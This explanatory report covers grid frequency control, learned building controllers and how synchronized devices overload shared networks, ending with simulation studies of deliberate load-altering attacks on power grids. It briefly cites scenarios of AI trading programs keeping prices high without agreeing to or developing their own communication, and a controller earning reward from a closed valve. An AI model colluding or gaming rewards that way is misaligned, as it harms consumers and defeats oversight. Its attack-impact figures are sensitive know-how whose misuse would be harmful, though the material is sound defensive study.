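# Safety constraints for AI controllers of buildings, power grids and industrial plants under coordinated manipulation

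## How a power grid stays in balance and what a learned controller does

A controller is a device or program that measures the state of a physical system and adjusts the system in response. Examples include a room thermostat and the equipment that sets the valves in a chemical plant or the steam flow to a turbine. Engineers have traditionally written the rules for such controllers by hand. In a learned controller, the rule for acting, called the policy, comes from fitting a program to data or to a simulation. Researchers and companies are trying learned controllers in buildings, power grids and industrial plants, mostly hoping to save energy.

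In buildings, power grids and industrial plants, many devices share one physical system, which can become unsafe even when each device stays within its own limits. A heat pump may keep its house comfortable and never exceed its rated power, but if every heat pump on the street runs at the same hour, the cable under the street can overload. The same problem can occur across a whole country, either by accident or because somebody manipulates many devices together. How serious it is depends on how much spare capacity the grid has.

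### Supply, demand and frequency

Power stations feed a transmission network, which carries electricity over long distances at 100,000 to 500,000 volts. Distribution networks then carry it at lower voltages to streets and buildings. Transmission uses high voltage because, for a given power, a higher voltage means a smaller current (P = V·I), which wastes less energy as heat (Huang, Cardenas and Baldick, 2019, *Not Everything is Dark and Gloomy*). The wires store practically no electricity, so power stations and other sources have to supply what customers are using at every moment.

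Any mismatch between the supply of power and the demand for it changes the grid's frequency, the number of cycles that alternating current completes per second. The frequency is normally 50 hertz (Hz) in Europe and 60 Hz in North America. In a conventional power station, a turbine turns a generator in step with that cycle. When customers draw more power than the turbines deliver, the difference comes from the energy stored in the rotating machines, so they slow down and the frequency falls. A surplus speeds them up. Because all the generators on an interconnected grid turn in step, the frequency is almost the same everywhere on it, and a meter plugged into any wall socket can show whether the whole grid is in balance.

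Voltage reflects local conditions more than frequency does. It drops where demand is heavy at the end of a long line and rises where rooftop solar panels send power back into the local network, so a grid can run at the correct frequency while one town has a bad voltage. The two problems can also worsen each other, because generators disconnect when the voltage around them strays too far, which upsets the balance of supply and demand.

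### What happens when a power station fails

Suppose a power station of 1 gigawatt (GW), roughly one large nuclear reactor, suddenly drops off the grid. Consumption has not changed, so for the first moment the missing power comes from the rotation of all the machines still connected. Engineers call the machines' resistance to a change in speed inertia.

The speed of the fall follows from a short calculation. Let E be the energy stored in all the rotating machines, ΔP the generation minus the consumption, and f₀ the normal frequency. Rotational energy grows with the square of the speed, so machines that lose 1% of their energy slow down by only about half a percent. The stored energy changes at the rate ΔP, and therefore

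df/dt = f₀ · ΔP / (2E)

On a 50 Hz grid with 100 gigawatt-seconds of stored rotational energy, losing 1 GW of generation initially changes the frequency by 50 × (−1) / (2 × 100) = −0.25 Hz per second. At that rate, the frequency would reach 49.2 Hz in a little over three seconds. The formula is accurate only at the start, because reserves soon begin to shrink ΔP.

Real grids resemble this example. NESO, which operates Great Britain's electricity system, models its grid with the same physics, treating all the country's rotating machines as a single mass. Its rules have required at least 120 gigavolt-ampere-seconds of inertia (equivalent here to gigawatt-seconds). NESO's *Frequency Risk and Control Report 2025 Supplementary Report* (2026) argues for lowering the minimum to 102, after the regulator had declined to approve the change without more information. At the lower minimum, a 1 GW loss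 would make frequency initially fall at about 0.25 Hz per second, up from 0.21.

Grids are under pressure to run with less inertia because most wind and solar power connects through electronics and adds no rotating mass. With less inertia, frequency falls faster after a loss of generation, leaving less time for other responses to work. The faster fall can also enlarge the original loss, because some small generators have relays that disconnect them when the frequency changes too quickly. A British funding scheme greatly reduced this risk by helping generators upgrade or replace such relays. NESO estimates that the relays could still disconnect less than 400 megawatts (MW) of capacity, including safety margins.

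Inertia slows the fall, but stopping it takes reserves, which are power stations, batteries and flexible loads that stand ready to change their output or consumption. *The Dark Side of Flexibility* (Myrén, Afzal and Asplund, 2025) describes Sweden's reserves, the quickest of which responds in about a second and the slowest within 15 minutes. After a sudden loss of supply, the reserves and the last-resort protections act in the following order.

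| What acts | Trigger | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Inertia of rotating machines | Any imbalance | Immediate |
| Fast frequency reserve (up to 100 MW) | Between 49.7 and 49.5 Hz | 0.7 to 1.3 seconds |
| Containment reserve for disturbances (up to 567 MW) | Below 49.9 Hz | Seconds |
| Automatic restoration reserve | Any deviation from 50 Hz | Within 5 minutes |
| Manual restoration reserve | The operator's order | Within 15 minutes |
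| Under-frequency load shedding | 48.8 Hz | Automatic |
| Large power stations disconnect to protect themselves | Below 47.5 Hz | Automatic |

Operators size the reserves by the N-1 criterion, which requires a grid of N components to keep working after losing any single large one. For the Nordic countries, which share one synchronous grid, the largest such loss is 1,450 MW. Britain applies the same idea through a list of "secured events". According to a review by the British energy regulator, Ofgem (2026), if any event on the list would push the frequency or voltage past its limit, NESO has to change how it is running the system before the event happens.

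Three Nordic disturbances that Myrén and colleagues describe show how the layers perform. In 2011 the Oskarshamn 3 reactor disconnected while supplying 1,400 MW, just within the N-1 design loss. The frequency fell to 49.36 Hz in about ten seconds, and reserves restored it to 49.8 Hz within 25 seconds. In February 2023 the flow on the Nordlink undersea cable unexpectedly reversed, creating an imbalance of 1,675 MW, which exceeded the design loss. The frequency fell to 49.41 Hz and then recovered. Two months later a maintenance failure in Sweden lowered the voltage, and several generators, including two reactors at Forsmark, disconnected, removing 2,130 MW. The frequency fell to 49.3 Hz in eight seconds before emergency imports and reserves stopped the decline. None of the three disturbances triggered load shedding, which is set at 48.8 Hz.

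Two of those three losses were larger than the N-1 criterion covers, and the grid survived both. The criterion is therefore a minimum for planning, and a larger loss does not always cause a blackout. The criterion also does not cover every kind of failure, and British planners now add a separate category for several units failing together, such as the three units whose failure on 14 March 2025 removed about 1.8 GW. Earlier editions of the British risk analysis assumed that a large event of this kind would happen once in twenty years. The 2025 edition estimates 0.73 such events a year.

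If the reserves are not enough, relays automatically disconnect blocks of customers that the operator has chosen in advance, sparing hospitals and other critical sites. This is called under-frequency load shedding. It is meant to raise the frequency before power stations disconnect to protect their machinery, since each station lost makes the shortage worse. Huang and colleagues stress that a small outage of this kind is a success if it prevents a collapse of the whole system, which operators would need days to restart.

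Relays also protect individual lines. A relay disconnects a line that carries too much current, sooner if the overload is severe. The power then shifts to the remaining lines, which may overload in turn. The N-1 criterion guards against this on the transmission network. It does not apply to distribution networks, which usually have only one path to each customer, and the street cable in the earlier example has no backup. Regulators accept that a failure on a distribution network cuts power to a neighborhood.

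### What a controller does in a heated building

Every controller repeats the same loop of measuring, computing an action, carrying it out and measuring again. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump and Underfloor Heating Control* (Manjavacas, Suárez-Caro and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller in an occupied house in Madrid with thirteen separately heated zones. Every half hour, the program takes in the indoor temperatures, the humidity, the sunshine and the time of year, and computes how warm the heat pump should make the water and which floor valves should open. Relays move the valves, the floor slowly warms or cools, and half an hour later the sensors measure the result.

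Controllers differ in the middle step. A thermostat follows a fixed rule. It switches the heating on when the room falls to 20 °C, switches it off at 21 °C, and changes nothing in between. The gap keeps the equipment from switching constantly, but the temperature swings by at least 1.1 °C, according to the review of heating and cooling control by Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues (2026), *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control*. Most commercial systems use a smoother rule that opens a valve further the colder the room is, and keeps adding to the correction for as long as the room stays off target. Neither rule accounts for future conditions, which is a weakness in a house with underfloor heating because heat that enters the floor now will still be reaching the room long after the sun has come out.

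Model predictive control plans ahead using a mathematical model of the building. At each step, it calculates the series of actions over the coming hours or days that would cost least while keeping the temperature within limits. It carries out only the first action, then measures again and repeats the calculation. The limits are explicit conditions in the calculation, which makes them easy to inspect, but the result is only as good as the model. Someone has to build a model for each building, and the computer has to solve a new optimization problem at every step.

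Reinforcement learning moves most of this work to a period before operation. The program tries actions, receives a score after each one, and gradually changes its policy so as to collect a higher total. The score is the reward. The total that training maximizes is usually

G = r₁ + γ·r₂ + γ²·r₃ + …

where r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after it, and γ a number a little below 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. Once training has finished, running the policy takes almost no computing: measurements go in and an action comes out.

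For a heated building, a typical reward has the form

r = −(w₁ × cost of energy + w₂ × degrees outside the comfort range)

with weights w₁ and w₂ that the designer picks. This looks harmless, but it changes what a limit is. In the predictive controller above, the comfort range is a boundary. Here it has a price, and if energy is expensive enough the best-scoring policy will let the room get cold. Training also maximizes the reward exactly as the designer wrote it. While developing a cooling controller for hotels, Ali, Rehman and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Valves*, found that paying the program for using less energy than a target created a bad solution, in which a closed valve kept earning reward while the rooms grew uncomfortable. They set that bonus to zero.

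Trial and error in an occupied building would mean weeks of cold rooms and worn-out pumps, so developers usually train the controller in a simulator, a computer model of the building that can run through years of weather in a short time. They then have to do some of the modeling work that reinforcement learning was supposed to avoid, and the policy they get is fitted to a simulator that differs from the real building.

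The Madrid house differed from the simulator in mundane ways. A metal cabinet weakened the Wi-Fi signal to the valve relays, so some commands arrived late. Two of the measurements used in the simulator were not available in the house. The simulator also left out how shower steam spread through open bathroom doors, and the team had to rebuild that part of the model. Sunshine through a large glass front warmed the living room past its upper temperature limit even with the heating valves fully closed.

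Reinforcement learning and model predictive control can overlap. Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, tested a reinforcement learner that builds its own model of a house from past records, without a simulator, and plans with it much as a predictive controller does. They estimate that installing the learner in another house would take about six working days, compared with nine for their predictive controller.

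How much of the building a learned program controls also matters. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues distinguish four arrangements. The program may only tune an existing controller's settings, only choose the target temperature for that controller, work alongside a predictive controller, or drive valves and fans directly. In the last arrangement, the program's output reaches the equipment unchecked unless the designer adds a separate check. A bad policy can do less damage when an ordinary controller underneath still rejects impossible commands, but that controller will follow a badly chosen target temperature, and such targets in thousands of buildings at once would affect the grid.

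### Local limits, shared limits and aggregators

The limits in the heating example are local, meaning that a device or site can check them by itself. The room has a thermometer, and the heat pump's maximum power is on its nameplate. A shared limit applies to the combined effect of many devices, such as the capacity of the street cable or the permitted range of the grid's frequency. A single heat pump cannot check the cable's limit by itself, because the load on the cable also depends on the neighbors' heat pumps. Frequency is a partial exception because any device can measure it, but the reading shows only the current balance, not what a million other devices will do in the next second.

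Grid operators increasingly rely on devices in homes and businesses to help balance supply and demand. Demand response means changing electricity use on request or in reaction to a price. For example, a heat pump may pause for half an hour at the evening peak, or a car may charge at three in the morning. One heat pump is too small to matter to an operator, so companies called aggregators control many customers' devices remotely as a group and sell the combined flexibility. The UK has begun to set rules for these companies, which are called load controllers in UK law.

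A 2023 forecast cited by Myrén and colleagues put Sweden's flexible capacity at 1,747 MW in 2025 and 8,000 MW in 2030. More than half of the 2030 figure would be plants that make hydrogen from electricity, with heat pumps at 1,300 MW, large batteries at 1,200 MW and car charging at 500 MW. These devices are useful to the grid operator because they can respond within seconds and replace some of the steadying effect that is lost with the old rotating machines. They also allow a single company's instructions to affect the grid in a way that only power stations once could. An aggregator's software can check every customer's local limits, but it has no data on the state of the cables between them unless the network company shares it.

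### How far learned control of buildings had got by late 2026

Learned control of buildings was still mostly done in simulation in late 2026. A November 2026 review by Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues found few full-scale demonstrations in real buildings with commercial hardware. Its figures come from two earlier reviews. The first, by Wang and Hong in 2020, found that 11% of reinforcement learning studies had reached a real building, a share that may well be out of date. The second, an April 2026 review of digital twins (detailed building simulators kept up to date with live measurements), found that only seven of the studies it surveyed, or 14%, reported more than twelve months of continuous operation in a real building, and none reported more than 24.

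Manjavacas and colleagues, several of whom work for a manufacturer of heating equipment, call commercial controllers of this type "virtually non-existent". Their own trial in Madrid ran from 24 March to 5 April 2026, in mild weather and without a conventional controller for comparison, so it shows that the system works in an occupied house but does not establish any savings. The hotel system of Ali and colleagues covers 104 cooling and ventilation units, but it runs in shadow mode, meaning that it logs the valve positions it would choose while the existing controls run the building.

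Field tests of learned controllers have given encouraging but imprecise results. Mulayim and colleagues ran reinforcement learning and predictive control for a month each in the same occupied house in Indiana. Compared with a constant temperature setting, the learned controller saved 20.9% of the heat pump's energy and the predictive controller saved 18.1%. The uncertainty ranges, 2.6 to 38.3% and 4.4 to 30.9%, overlap almost entirely, so the test does not show that either method saves more. The learned controller kept the house cooler, and the occupants complained three times. By the team's count, all earlier published field tests of reinforcement learning in homes totaled 43 days.

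Learned controllers have a somewhat longer record in larger buildings. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes live trials on the cooling systems of two commercial sites, which saved 13% and 9% compared with controls that engineers had recently tuned. The November review cites a two-month trial in which a learned controller kept temperatures in a real building much closer to target than the best fixed rule did, without using more energy. Data centers and chemical plants also have working systems.

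None of this work has produced a controller that a company can install anywhere. *Building2Building* (2026), which introduces a large set of simulated buildings for testing, notes that policies trained in one building rarely work in others. It also cites a 2025 review that found inconsistent savings across more than a hundred field deployments.

These trials also measured comfort and energy in one building at a time. Research on demand response has a similar gap. Vázquez-Canteli and Nagy reviewed reinforcement learning for this purpose in 2019 and found that most articles modeled a single controller whose actions did not affect its environment. Such studies treat the price signal and the grid as given, so they cannot show what happens when thousands of controllers react to the same signal together.

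## How devices that are each safe can overload a shared system

Suppose 10,000 homes each have a 5 kW electric heater, and their local network can carry 20 MW. On an ordinary winter day, each thermostat runs its heater about 30% of the time. The homes cool down and warm up at different times, so about 3,000 heaters run at once and draw 15 MW. If all 10,000 ran together, they would draw 50 MW, two and a half times what the network can carry, even though no home would have exceeded its own limit.

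Network companies count on this spread, which engineers call diversity. It is very reliable as long as the heaters switch on and off independently. With N heaters of power P, each running with probability p, the average load is N·p·P and its standard deviation is

σ = P · √(N·p·(1 − p))

which here is 5 kW × √2,100, or about 0.23 MW. The network's limit lies 5 MW above the average load. That is about 22 standard deviations, so chance alone would practically never cause an overload.

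Even a weak correlation between the heaters changes this. If every pair of heaters has a correlation ρ, the standard deviation of their total load grows by a factor of √(1 + (N − 1)·ρ). A correlation of 0.01 is too small to notice by comparing two houses, but it raises the standard deviation to 2.3 MW, which puts the limit only about two standard deviations from the mean.

An overload can also happen when only some of the homes take part. If a share s of the homes switches on together while the rest behave as usual, the load is 50·s + 15·(1 − s) MW. It reaches 20 MW when s is one seventh, or about 1,430 homes.

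Loss of diversity means that devices that normally run at different times start running at the same time. Someone can cause this deliberately, but ordinary schedules, prices, protection settings and the end of a demand-response event can also cause it by accident.

### Common schedules and default settings

Many thermostats let a house cool overnight and reheat it before the occupants wake. If thousands of owners keep the same default wake-up time, their heaters start together. They also stay on together, because a house that has been cooling for seven hours needs continuous heating for a while.

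Lee and Zhang (2022), in *Unintended consequences of smart thermostats in the transition to electrified heating*, found that smart thermostats made high daily peaks in heating demand more frequent and raised the overall peak. The two Cornell University researchers used records from 2,200 New York customers of the thermostat maker ecobee, according to S&P Global (2022). Peak demand rose by nearly 50%, according to Cornell's announcement, which Belshaw quotes in *Unintended consequences of smart thermostats*. If hundreds of homes have a 6:00 setting, demand peaks at about 6:05, World-Energy reported.

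These records cover heating, which causes a peak on the grid only where the heat comes from electricity. Zhang told Utility Dive that New York did not have the problem yet because heat pumps were still rare, but would as more homes installed them. The customers had also volunteered their data, so they may not be typical.

### Prices that respond to demand

A price can act as a common schedule. If a supplier publishes tomorrow's hourly prices and every home has a controller that picks the cheapest hours, the controllers will all pick the same hours, even though each one is working correctly.

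A further problem arises when the price itself depends on what the controllers do. Roozbehani, Dahleh and Mitter (2011), in *Volatility of Power Grids under Real-Time Pricing*, studied a market that passes the wholesale price straight on to consumers. The operator announces a price, and consumers adjust their use. The operator then observes the new demand, works out the price at which generators would supply that amount, and announces it as the next price. Consumers adjust again. In a simplified form, with λ for the price, D for demand and S for supply, each round obeys

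S(λₜ₊₁) = D(λₜ)

Let x be the percentage by which the price differs from the level that balances supply and demand. Close to that level,

xₜ₊₁ ≈ −(e_D / e_S) · xₜ

where e_D is the percentage by which demand falls when the price rises by 1%, and e_S is the percentage by which supply rises. If e_D is 0.5 and e_S is 1, a price that starts 10% too high is followed by one 5% too low and then one 2.5% too high, and the swings die out. If e_D is 1.2, the errors are 10%, 12% and 14.4%, and they keep growing.

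Roozbehani and colleagues proved a more general result without assuming that deviations are small. It depends on the maximal relative price elasticity, which is the largest possible ratio of consumers' to producers' price sensitivity. Prices become more volatile as this ratio rises, and the market may become unstable once it exceeds one. Demand response aims to make consumers more responsive to prices, so the better it works, the higher the ratio. Controllers also raise the ratio when they react to prices better than their owners could.

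The instability occurs because consumers in this model do not tell the operator in advance how much they would buy at each price, so the operator sets the next price from demand that the new price will immediately change. The model leaves out congested lines, energy losses and the capacity limits of power stations. It shows that this pricing loop can be unstable, but does not measure how close any real market is to instability.

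*Stability Analysis of Wholesale Electricity Markets under Dynamic Consumption Models* (Zhou, Roozbehani and colleagues, 2016) models consumers more realistically, so that people who postpone using electricity still have a backlog to work off. When consumers also take account of their past consumption, the market can remain stable under a wider range of conditions and settle faster, provided that the penalty for departing from normal use is large enough.

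### Power caps in data centers

A power cap can create a similar loop inside a data center. A job that trains an AI model alternates between computing at nearly full power and exchanging results at much lower power, typically every few seconds. When many jobs run independently, their power swings partly cancel, so the total swing grows with the square root of the number of jobs. For 100 equal jobs, the total is about 10 times the swing of one job, but it rises to 100 times if the jobs synchronize.

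Many facilities slow processors when total demand exceeds a cap, which links the jobs because each one's speed then depends on the others' power use. Le Roux Tardif (2026), in *Do Co-Located AI Training Jobs Synchronize?*, found that in theory a fast-acting cap mostly desynchronizes the jobs. It slows whichever jobs are computing when demand is high, so their peaks move away from the common peak. The cap brings the peaks together only if it responds more than half a cycle late. Jobs with nearly identical cycle times synchronize more easily, and a very uniform group can form several synchronized clusters even when the cap acts quickly.

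Sharing a resource is not enough to cause this. In the companion paper *Anonymous sharing is pairwise phase-blind*, Le Roux Tardif (2026) removed the delay and proved that two identical jobs sharing power or storage equally keep whatever gap they started with. The danger in the first model therefore comes from how the controller responds. Both papers use mathematics and simulation, not data from a working facility.

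*Rented Oscillations* (Alexakis, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) cites the power-cap prediction and proposes a remedy for workloads that synchronize during normal operation. A scheduler slows the workloads to a common pace, then delays each one so that its high-power phase coincides with the low-power phases of others. In one simulated facility, this reduced the typical fluctuation from 26.6 to 17.3 MW but slowed computing somewhat. Le Roux Tardif proposes giving the workloads different speeds as well as different starting points, which also slows computing somewhat.

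### Protection settings that act together

Safety rules can also make devices act at the same moment. In 2005 and 2006, Germany began requiring generators on its low-voltage network, including rooftop solar panels, to switch off immediately if the grid's frequency reached 50.2 Hz. Solar power was then a negligible part of the supply, according to Michael Döring of the consultancy Ecofys.

The rule made sense for a single installation. If a fault cuts a street off from the main grid, solar panels that keep running can leave its wires live and endanger people. An unusual frequency is one sign that this has happened, so a small generator that disconnects is doing the safe thing. ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission operators, explains in *Dispersed Generation Impact on CE Region Security* (2014) that the same setting is dangerous across a continent because all the installations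 share one frequency and therefore reach the threshold together.

By mid-2012 Germany had about 31 GW of solar capacity. At 50.2 Hz the grid has slightly too much power, so disconnecting some generation would help. But disconnecting all the panels set to disconnect at that frequency at once would turn the surplus into a severe shortage. *Grid-related ancillary services*, a page from the German economics ministry (BMWi), puts the loss at about 9 GW, while the European reserve could cover 3 GW. Döring's worst case was about 14 GW.

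The failure never happened, but Döring notes that grid frequency in Germany had already reached 50.2 Hz, the level that would have caused it, during the Italian blackout of 2003 and again during the European disturbance of 2006. ENTSO-E found in simulations that, before the repairs were complete, a mass disconnection on a sunny or windy day could make frequency fall too fast for the first stage of load shedding to prevent a collapse.

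Updating equipment to match a one-number change in the rule took years. *Study on the 50.2Hz Problem* (2011), by FNN, a German forum of network engineers, counted about 315,000 solar systems that needed new settings. Most required a technician's visit because usually only much larger systems allowed remote maintenance. FNN expected technicians to update 8,500 to 11,000 systems a month and estimated the cost at €65 million to €175 million. Some inverters, the devices that connect solar panels to the grid, were set to lower output gradually as frequency rises. Others kept a fixed shutoff threshold, but FNN proposed varying the threshold across inverter types so they would not all switch off together.

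Germany's System Stability Ordinance (*Systemstabilitätsverordnung*) made the retrofits compulsory from 26 July 2012. According to pv magazine's *Germany retrofits 200000 PV installations to meet 50 Hz requirement* (2014), the program had reached 200,000 systems by August 2014 but was running late because it involved so many network companies, owners, installers and manufacturers. pv Europe has since reported that all the solar systems covered by the ordinance have the new settings.

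Germany could not solve the problem alone. ENTSO-E calculated in 2014 that after the German and Italian programs, generators with 8,182 MW of capacity across continental Europe would still disconnect at 50.2 Hz, exceeding the limit of about 6,000 MW that it considered tolerable for the shared grid. BMWi also reported that wind, biomass and other plants with 27 GW of capacity would switch off if frequency fell to 49.5 Hz, making an existing power shortage worse.

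The British relays that react to rapid changes in frequency had the same flaw. An older document published by NESO warned that they could trigger load shedding, at a time when Britain had more than 9 GW of small generators. The lowest recommended relay setting was 0.125 Hz per second, and a loss of 1 GW at Britain's recent minimum inertia would start the frequency falling at 0.21 Hz per second.

### Data centers leaving the grid in Virginia

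On 10 July 2024, electricity consumers caused a similar event in northern Virginia, where data centers are densely concentrated. About 1,500 MW of demand disappeared, according to the *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* by NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid.

A protective device failed on a 230,000-volt line and caused a short circuit. Automatic equipment disconnected the line, then tried several times to reconnect it, since many faults clear by themselves. This fault was permanent, so each attempt caused another short circuit, for a total of six in 82 seconds. The equipment correctly cleared each one in less than a tenth of a second, but the local voltage briefly fell to between 25% and 40% of normal each time.

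Data centers protect their computers from such dips by switching to batteries or generators. Most return to the grid within moments, but many also count the dips and, after several close together (typically three within a minute), stay on backup power until staff reconnect them. About 1,260 MW of load disconnected this way almost simultaneously and did not return for hours. The line equipment and the data centers each followed a reasonable rule, and the loss came from how the rules interacted.

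The grid withstood the loss of demand. Frequency rose from 60 to 60.047 Hz and returned to normal in about four minutes, while operators acted to lower a local voltage that had risen 7% above normal. NERC was concerned that planners had long prepared for the sudden loss of a large power station, but not for such a large loss of demand.

Another 1,500 MW disconnected in the same area in February 2025. On 22 July 2026, a single line failure led to the largest such event yet for PJM, the regional grid operator. Data centers drawing 2,970 MW switched to backup power. The drop in demand raised the voltage, which caused a second group, drawing 1,099 MW, to disconnect. PJM's total load fell by about 3,800 MW, and operators needed nine minutes to bring the imbalance back within its limit. The event did not seriously damage reliability, but the second disconnection shows how one set of protective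 actions can trigger another.

Like data centers, some crypto-mining sites have cut their demand during voltage dips, even though the grid's equipment had cleared the faults normally (NERC, 2026).

### The rebound when devices return

Devices that stop together may also restart together. NERC warns that a large block of demand returning at once can be as hard to manage as a sudden change in generation, although the data centers' return in 2024 caused no significant trouble.

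Demand response can cause the same problem every time an aggregator uses it. Suppose an aggregator pauses all 10,000 heaters from the first example for an hour. The load falls by 15 MW, which helps the grid through its evening peak. But if every house cools below its thermostat's lower setting during that hour, all the heaters start when the pause ends, and together they draw 50 MW.

The rebound lasts until the houses have recovered the 15 megawatt-hours of heat they missed. Together the heaters supply 35 MW more than usual, so recovery takes about 26 minutes if heat losses stay the same. The heaters then switch off at nearly the same time and remain partly synchronized until differences between the houses spread out their cycles again. The aggregator can prevent most of this by restarting the heaters in groups or after random delays.

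Buildings that heat up in preparation for the event can also create a new peak before it begins. *Coordination Architecture Shapes Continuous Demand Response Outcomes in Building Districts* (Mohammadi, Kramer and Nagy, 2026) cites earlier work in which controllers acting separately produced higher peaks of this kind than a central controller did.

### What learning adds

These failures can occur without learned controllers, but learning could make some of them more likely. A company might train one policy and install it in thousands of homes. Neighboring homes have the same weather, time and electricity price, so the policy would receive similar inputs and often choose similar actions, much as if the homes shared a default setting. An engineer can see a 6:00 start time in a menu, but would have to run a learned policy on data from many homes to discover that it tends to start heaters at 6:00.

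Policies are hard to move from one building to another, which limits this risk for now, but companies will try to overcome that difficulty. Training a separate policy for each home might not restore diversity, because policies trained on the same weather and price records and rewarded for the same savings may still favor the same hours. These are inferences from how the policies work. The home trials described earlier tested one building at a time and could not measure such an effect.

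Controllers that keep learning after installation create another difficulty, because each one is adapting to neighbors that are also changing. If they all learn to use electricity at 3 a.m., the price at that hour may rise, and they may then all move to 4 a.m. Mohammadi and colleagues cite simulations in which controllers that learned at the same time were slow to settle on stable behavior. In another study they cite, such learning reduced peak demand and costs in large residential districts, but training became less stable as the number of buildings grew. Mohammadi and colleagues also cite a field trial in which coordination by reinforcement learning reduced peaks and energy use across 13 buildings on a district heating network while keeping the buildings comfortable.

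Mohammadi and colleagues tested how the division of control affects the result by simulating 25 homes in Vermont's cold climate, each with a heat pump, solar panels and a battery. The homes had to keep their combined electricity use close to a constant target while staying between 20 and 24 °C. The learned controllers trained on January conditions, then ran on February conditions without further learning.

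The simulation compared five designs. In the simplest, each home followed fixed rules. In the centralized design, a predictive controller directed every heat pump and battery. In the independent learning design, each home had its own policy, trained with a reward for the whole district's performance. The joint learning design used information about the whole district during training, but each home acted alone afterwards. The hybrid design used central predictive control for the batteries and a learned policy in each home for the heating.

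| Design | Average load above target | Typical hourly error | Time outside comfort range | Discomfort per home (degree-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 42.3% | 74.6% | 14.1% | 26.8 |
| Central predictive control | 8.8% | 56.7% | 24.8% | 105.9 |
| Independent learning | 24.8% | 61.5% | 17.5% | 46.9 |
| Joint learning | 37.8% | 71.7% | 19.2% | 125.6 |
| Hybrid | 4.8% | 57.1% | 16.8% | 102.5 |

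Mohammadi and colleagues conclude that the hybrid offers the best balance. It had the smallest average error and spread the changes in electricity use most evenly among the homes. The central controller repeatedly relied on a few homes, some of which became uncomfortable. Homes under the hybrid spent less time outside their comfort range than those under central control, but their total discomfort was almost as high, and more than twice that under independent learning.

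For a shared limit, the hourly error matters more than the average, because a cable can overload in one hour even if the day's average load is exactly right. On hourly error, the hybrid was no better than central predictive control and only slightly better than independent learning. All five designs typically missed the hourly target by more than half its value, though the target was deliberately difficult. The study did not test whether any design would overload a cable or transformer, and no learner trained under a firm limit on the district's total load.

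The two designs with the smallest average errors were the only ones that measured the district's total load while operating. In both learning designs, each home's controller had the target and data on its own conditions, but no measurement of what the other 24 homes were using. Training the policies together did not make up for this, since joint learning did worse than independent learning on all four measures in the table. The designs also differed in other ways, so the simulation cannot show how much of the gap came from the missing measurement. For example, the central controller had perfect forecasts, which no real operator has.

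The policies stayed fixed during the test month, so the results do not show what happens when installed controllers keep adapting to one another. Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, describe possible effects of such interactions in a grid where AI programs trade electricity. The programs might follow one another into the same trades and make prices volatile, or keep prices high without agreeing to. Different kinds of trading program might together produce chaotic price movements, and programs might develop their own ways of communicating.

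Darius and colleagues present these as exploratory scenarios, not measured events. Herding has the most support from other evidence, because ordinary thermostats already create common peaks and the pricing model shows how a shared price could amplify a common response. The German and Virginian cases involved fixed protection settings, so they are not evidence that learned controllers would collude or develop their own communication.

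## What studies found about deliberate, coordinated changes in demand

The heaters, solar panels and data centers described so far acted together by accident. In a load-altering attack, someone deliberately changes the electricity use of many customers at once to disturb the grid. Nearly all the evidence on such attacks comes from simulations, and published results range from no effect to a blackout of most of a country.

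The simulations assume that the attacker already controls the devices. They therefore show how large a disturbance a grid can absorb, but not how likely it is that anyone could cause one. They also omit false measurements, a separate problem that can mislead operators and controllers.

### The dispute of 2018 and 2019

In *BlackIoT*, Soltan, Mittal and Poor (2018) found that a sudden rise in demand of about 30% shut down a small model grid in less than ten seconds. The frequency dropped below 58.2 Hz, and the generators disconnected to prevent damage. The model was a common test case with 315 MW of demand, three generators and nine buses, which are the points where lines, generators and customers connect. They used it only to study frequency and modelled the flow of power through the lines separately, because they knew of no realistic frequency model of a large grid that academic researchers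 could use.

To study line failures, the team used data on the Polish transmission network at its summer peaks in 2004 and 2008. In the 2008 version, a 1% rise in demand started a cascade of line failures. After five rounds, 263 lines had failed and 86% of the demand had lost its supply. The same rise in the 2004 version caused one line to fail, and no customers lost power. The team also estimated that, in the worst case, a 5% rise in demand would increase the cost of running the 2004 grid by about 20%, because the operator would have to call on expensive reserve generators.

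A year later, Huang and colleagues studied the same question on a model of a real regional grid in North America. The grid, which its operator did not allow them to name, has more than 5,000 buses and, by their figures, about 82 GW of demand. They simulated frequency and line flows together and modeled four kinds of protection: relays that disconnect generators at unsafe frequencies, under-frequency load shedding, relays on overloaded lines, and relays that respond to unsafe voltages.

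| Study | Model grid | Sudden rise in demand | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soltan and colleagues | Nine-bus test case, 315 MW | About 30% | All generators disconnect |
| Soltan and colleagues | Poland 2004, 18 GW | 1% | One line fails, no outage |
| Soltan and colleagues | Poland 2004, 18 GW | 10% | 11 lines fail, 46% of demand loses power |
| Soltan and colleagues | Poland 2008, 21 GW | 1% | 263 lines fail, 86% of demand loses power |
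| Huang and colleagues | North American region, 82 GW | 1% | No protection acts |
| Huang and colleagues | North American region, 82 GW | 10% | Relays shed 5% of demand |
| Huang and colleagues | North American region, 82 GW | 30% | Relays shed 25% of demand and the grid splits into islands, but there is no blackout |

### Why the results differ

The two papers disagree most about the 1% rise in demand. In the Polish model it amounts to 210 MW, much less than the single losses that the N-1 criterion covers. Huang and colleagues cite Texas, where the operator keeps at least 2,700 MW in reserve in case two nuclear units fail together, while 1% of the state's peak demand is about 700 MW. They conclude that the 2008 Polish model probably represents a grid that does not meet the criterion.

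Soltan and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. Extra demand and a lost power station can leave the same gap between supply and demand, but power flows along different routes in each case, so lines may overload even when reserves are ample. Huang and colleagues agree that the routes differ, but reply that a 1% rise spread across a whole grid is unlikely to add more than about 1% to the flow on most lines, and that operators are unlikely to run lines close enough to the point of disconnection for that to matter.

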